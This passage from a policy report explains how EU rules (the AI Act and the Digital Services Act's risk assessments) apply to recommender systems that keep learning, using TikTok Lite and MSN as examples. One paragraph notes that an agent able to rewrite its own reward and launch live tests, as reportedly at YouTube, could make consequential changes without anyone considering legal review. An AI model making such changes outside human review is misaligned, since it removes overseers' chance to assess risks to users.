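The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems that continue to learn. The Act normally requires a new assessment after a "substantial modification", such as a change in a system's purpose. According to the European Commission's *Recital 128*, changes a system makes by learning don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and assessed them at the start. Article 43(4), whose original wording appears in myctrl.tools' *Article 43.4*, also requires the provider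 to describe these changes in the technical documentation.

The protection depends on how specific that description has to be. "The model will adjust its weights to increase clicks" describes a process but allows almost any result. Someone can check a limit such as "No group's share of advertisements will differ from its share of the eligible audience by more than five percentage points."

Few of the systems in this field are high-risk under the Act. The category covers uses such as credit scoring and hiring, but not ranking products in a shop or videos in a feed. The Act's original list does include software for placing targeted job advertisements, so an advertising system that learns whom to show vacancies to could need an assessment.

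These duties do not apply yet. A law amending the Act took effect on 27 July 2026. It delayed the high-risk duties by 16 months for the listed uses and 12 months for AI in certain regulated products, according to the guide *Digital Omnibus on AI*. The duties for the listed uses will now apply from 2 December 2027, according to *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* by AKOS, Slovenia's communications regulator.

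### Does a learning ranker ever trigger a new risk assessment?

The EU's Digital Services Act is more relevant to feeds and search engines. Article 34 applies to platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. They must assess risks such as harm to public health, elections, children and fundamental rights, and consider how their recommender systems affect those risks. They must do this at least once a year and before deploying "functionalities that are likely to have a critical impact" on the risks.

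The additional assessment suits a product launch. In April 2024, the European Commission opened proceedings against TikTok over a TikTok Lite programme that gave users points for activities such as watching videos. The Commission suspected that TikTok had launched it in France and Spain without first properly assessing the risks. TikTok agreed to withdraw the programme from the EU, and the Commission made that commitment binding in August. The programme was a distinct feature with a launch date, so it was clear when TikTok should have done the assessment.

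A ranker that keeps learning has no such date. At MSN's pace of 288 policies a day, a platform would deploy about 105,000 policies between annual assessments. Each might differ too little from the last to reasonably count as a new functionality with a critical impact, but the accumulated change could still be large. Under the plain wording of the Act, ordinary learning would therefore probably never trigger an assessment before the next annual one.

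Changes to the learning process could trigger an assessment. Switching from a model that engineers update every month to one that learns from users every minute is a deployment with a specific date, and it might greatly affect the risks. Changing the reward, for example from clicks to time spent on the site, might also do so. The company can assess these changes beforehand because someone has to decide to make them. But if an agent can rewrite the reward and start a live test itself, as at YouTube, it may make that decision without anyone considering whether the law requires an assessment.

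The 2026 amendments give the EU's AI Office sole authority over certain AI systems built into very large platforms and search engines, according to NetLaw's *The EU's AI Act Is Already Changing*. The AI Office is part of the Commission, which also supervises the largest platforms under the Digital Services Act, and that could make it easier to combine the two approaches. A platform could state in its annual assessment how far its ranker may change the mix of content, overall and for groups such as teenagers, and reassess whenever the ranker crosses a limit. The Digital Services Act does not explicitly require such limits or define "critical impact", so for now each platform must decide when gradual learning has changed its service enough to require a new assessment.
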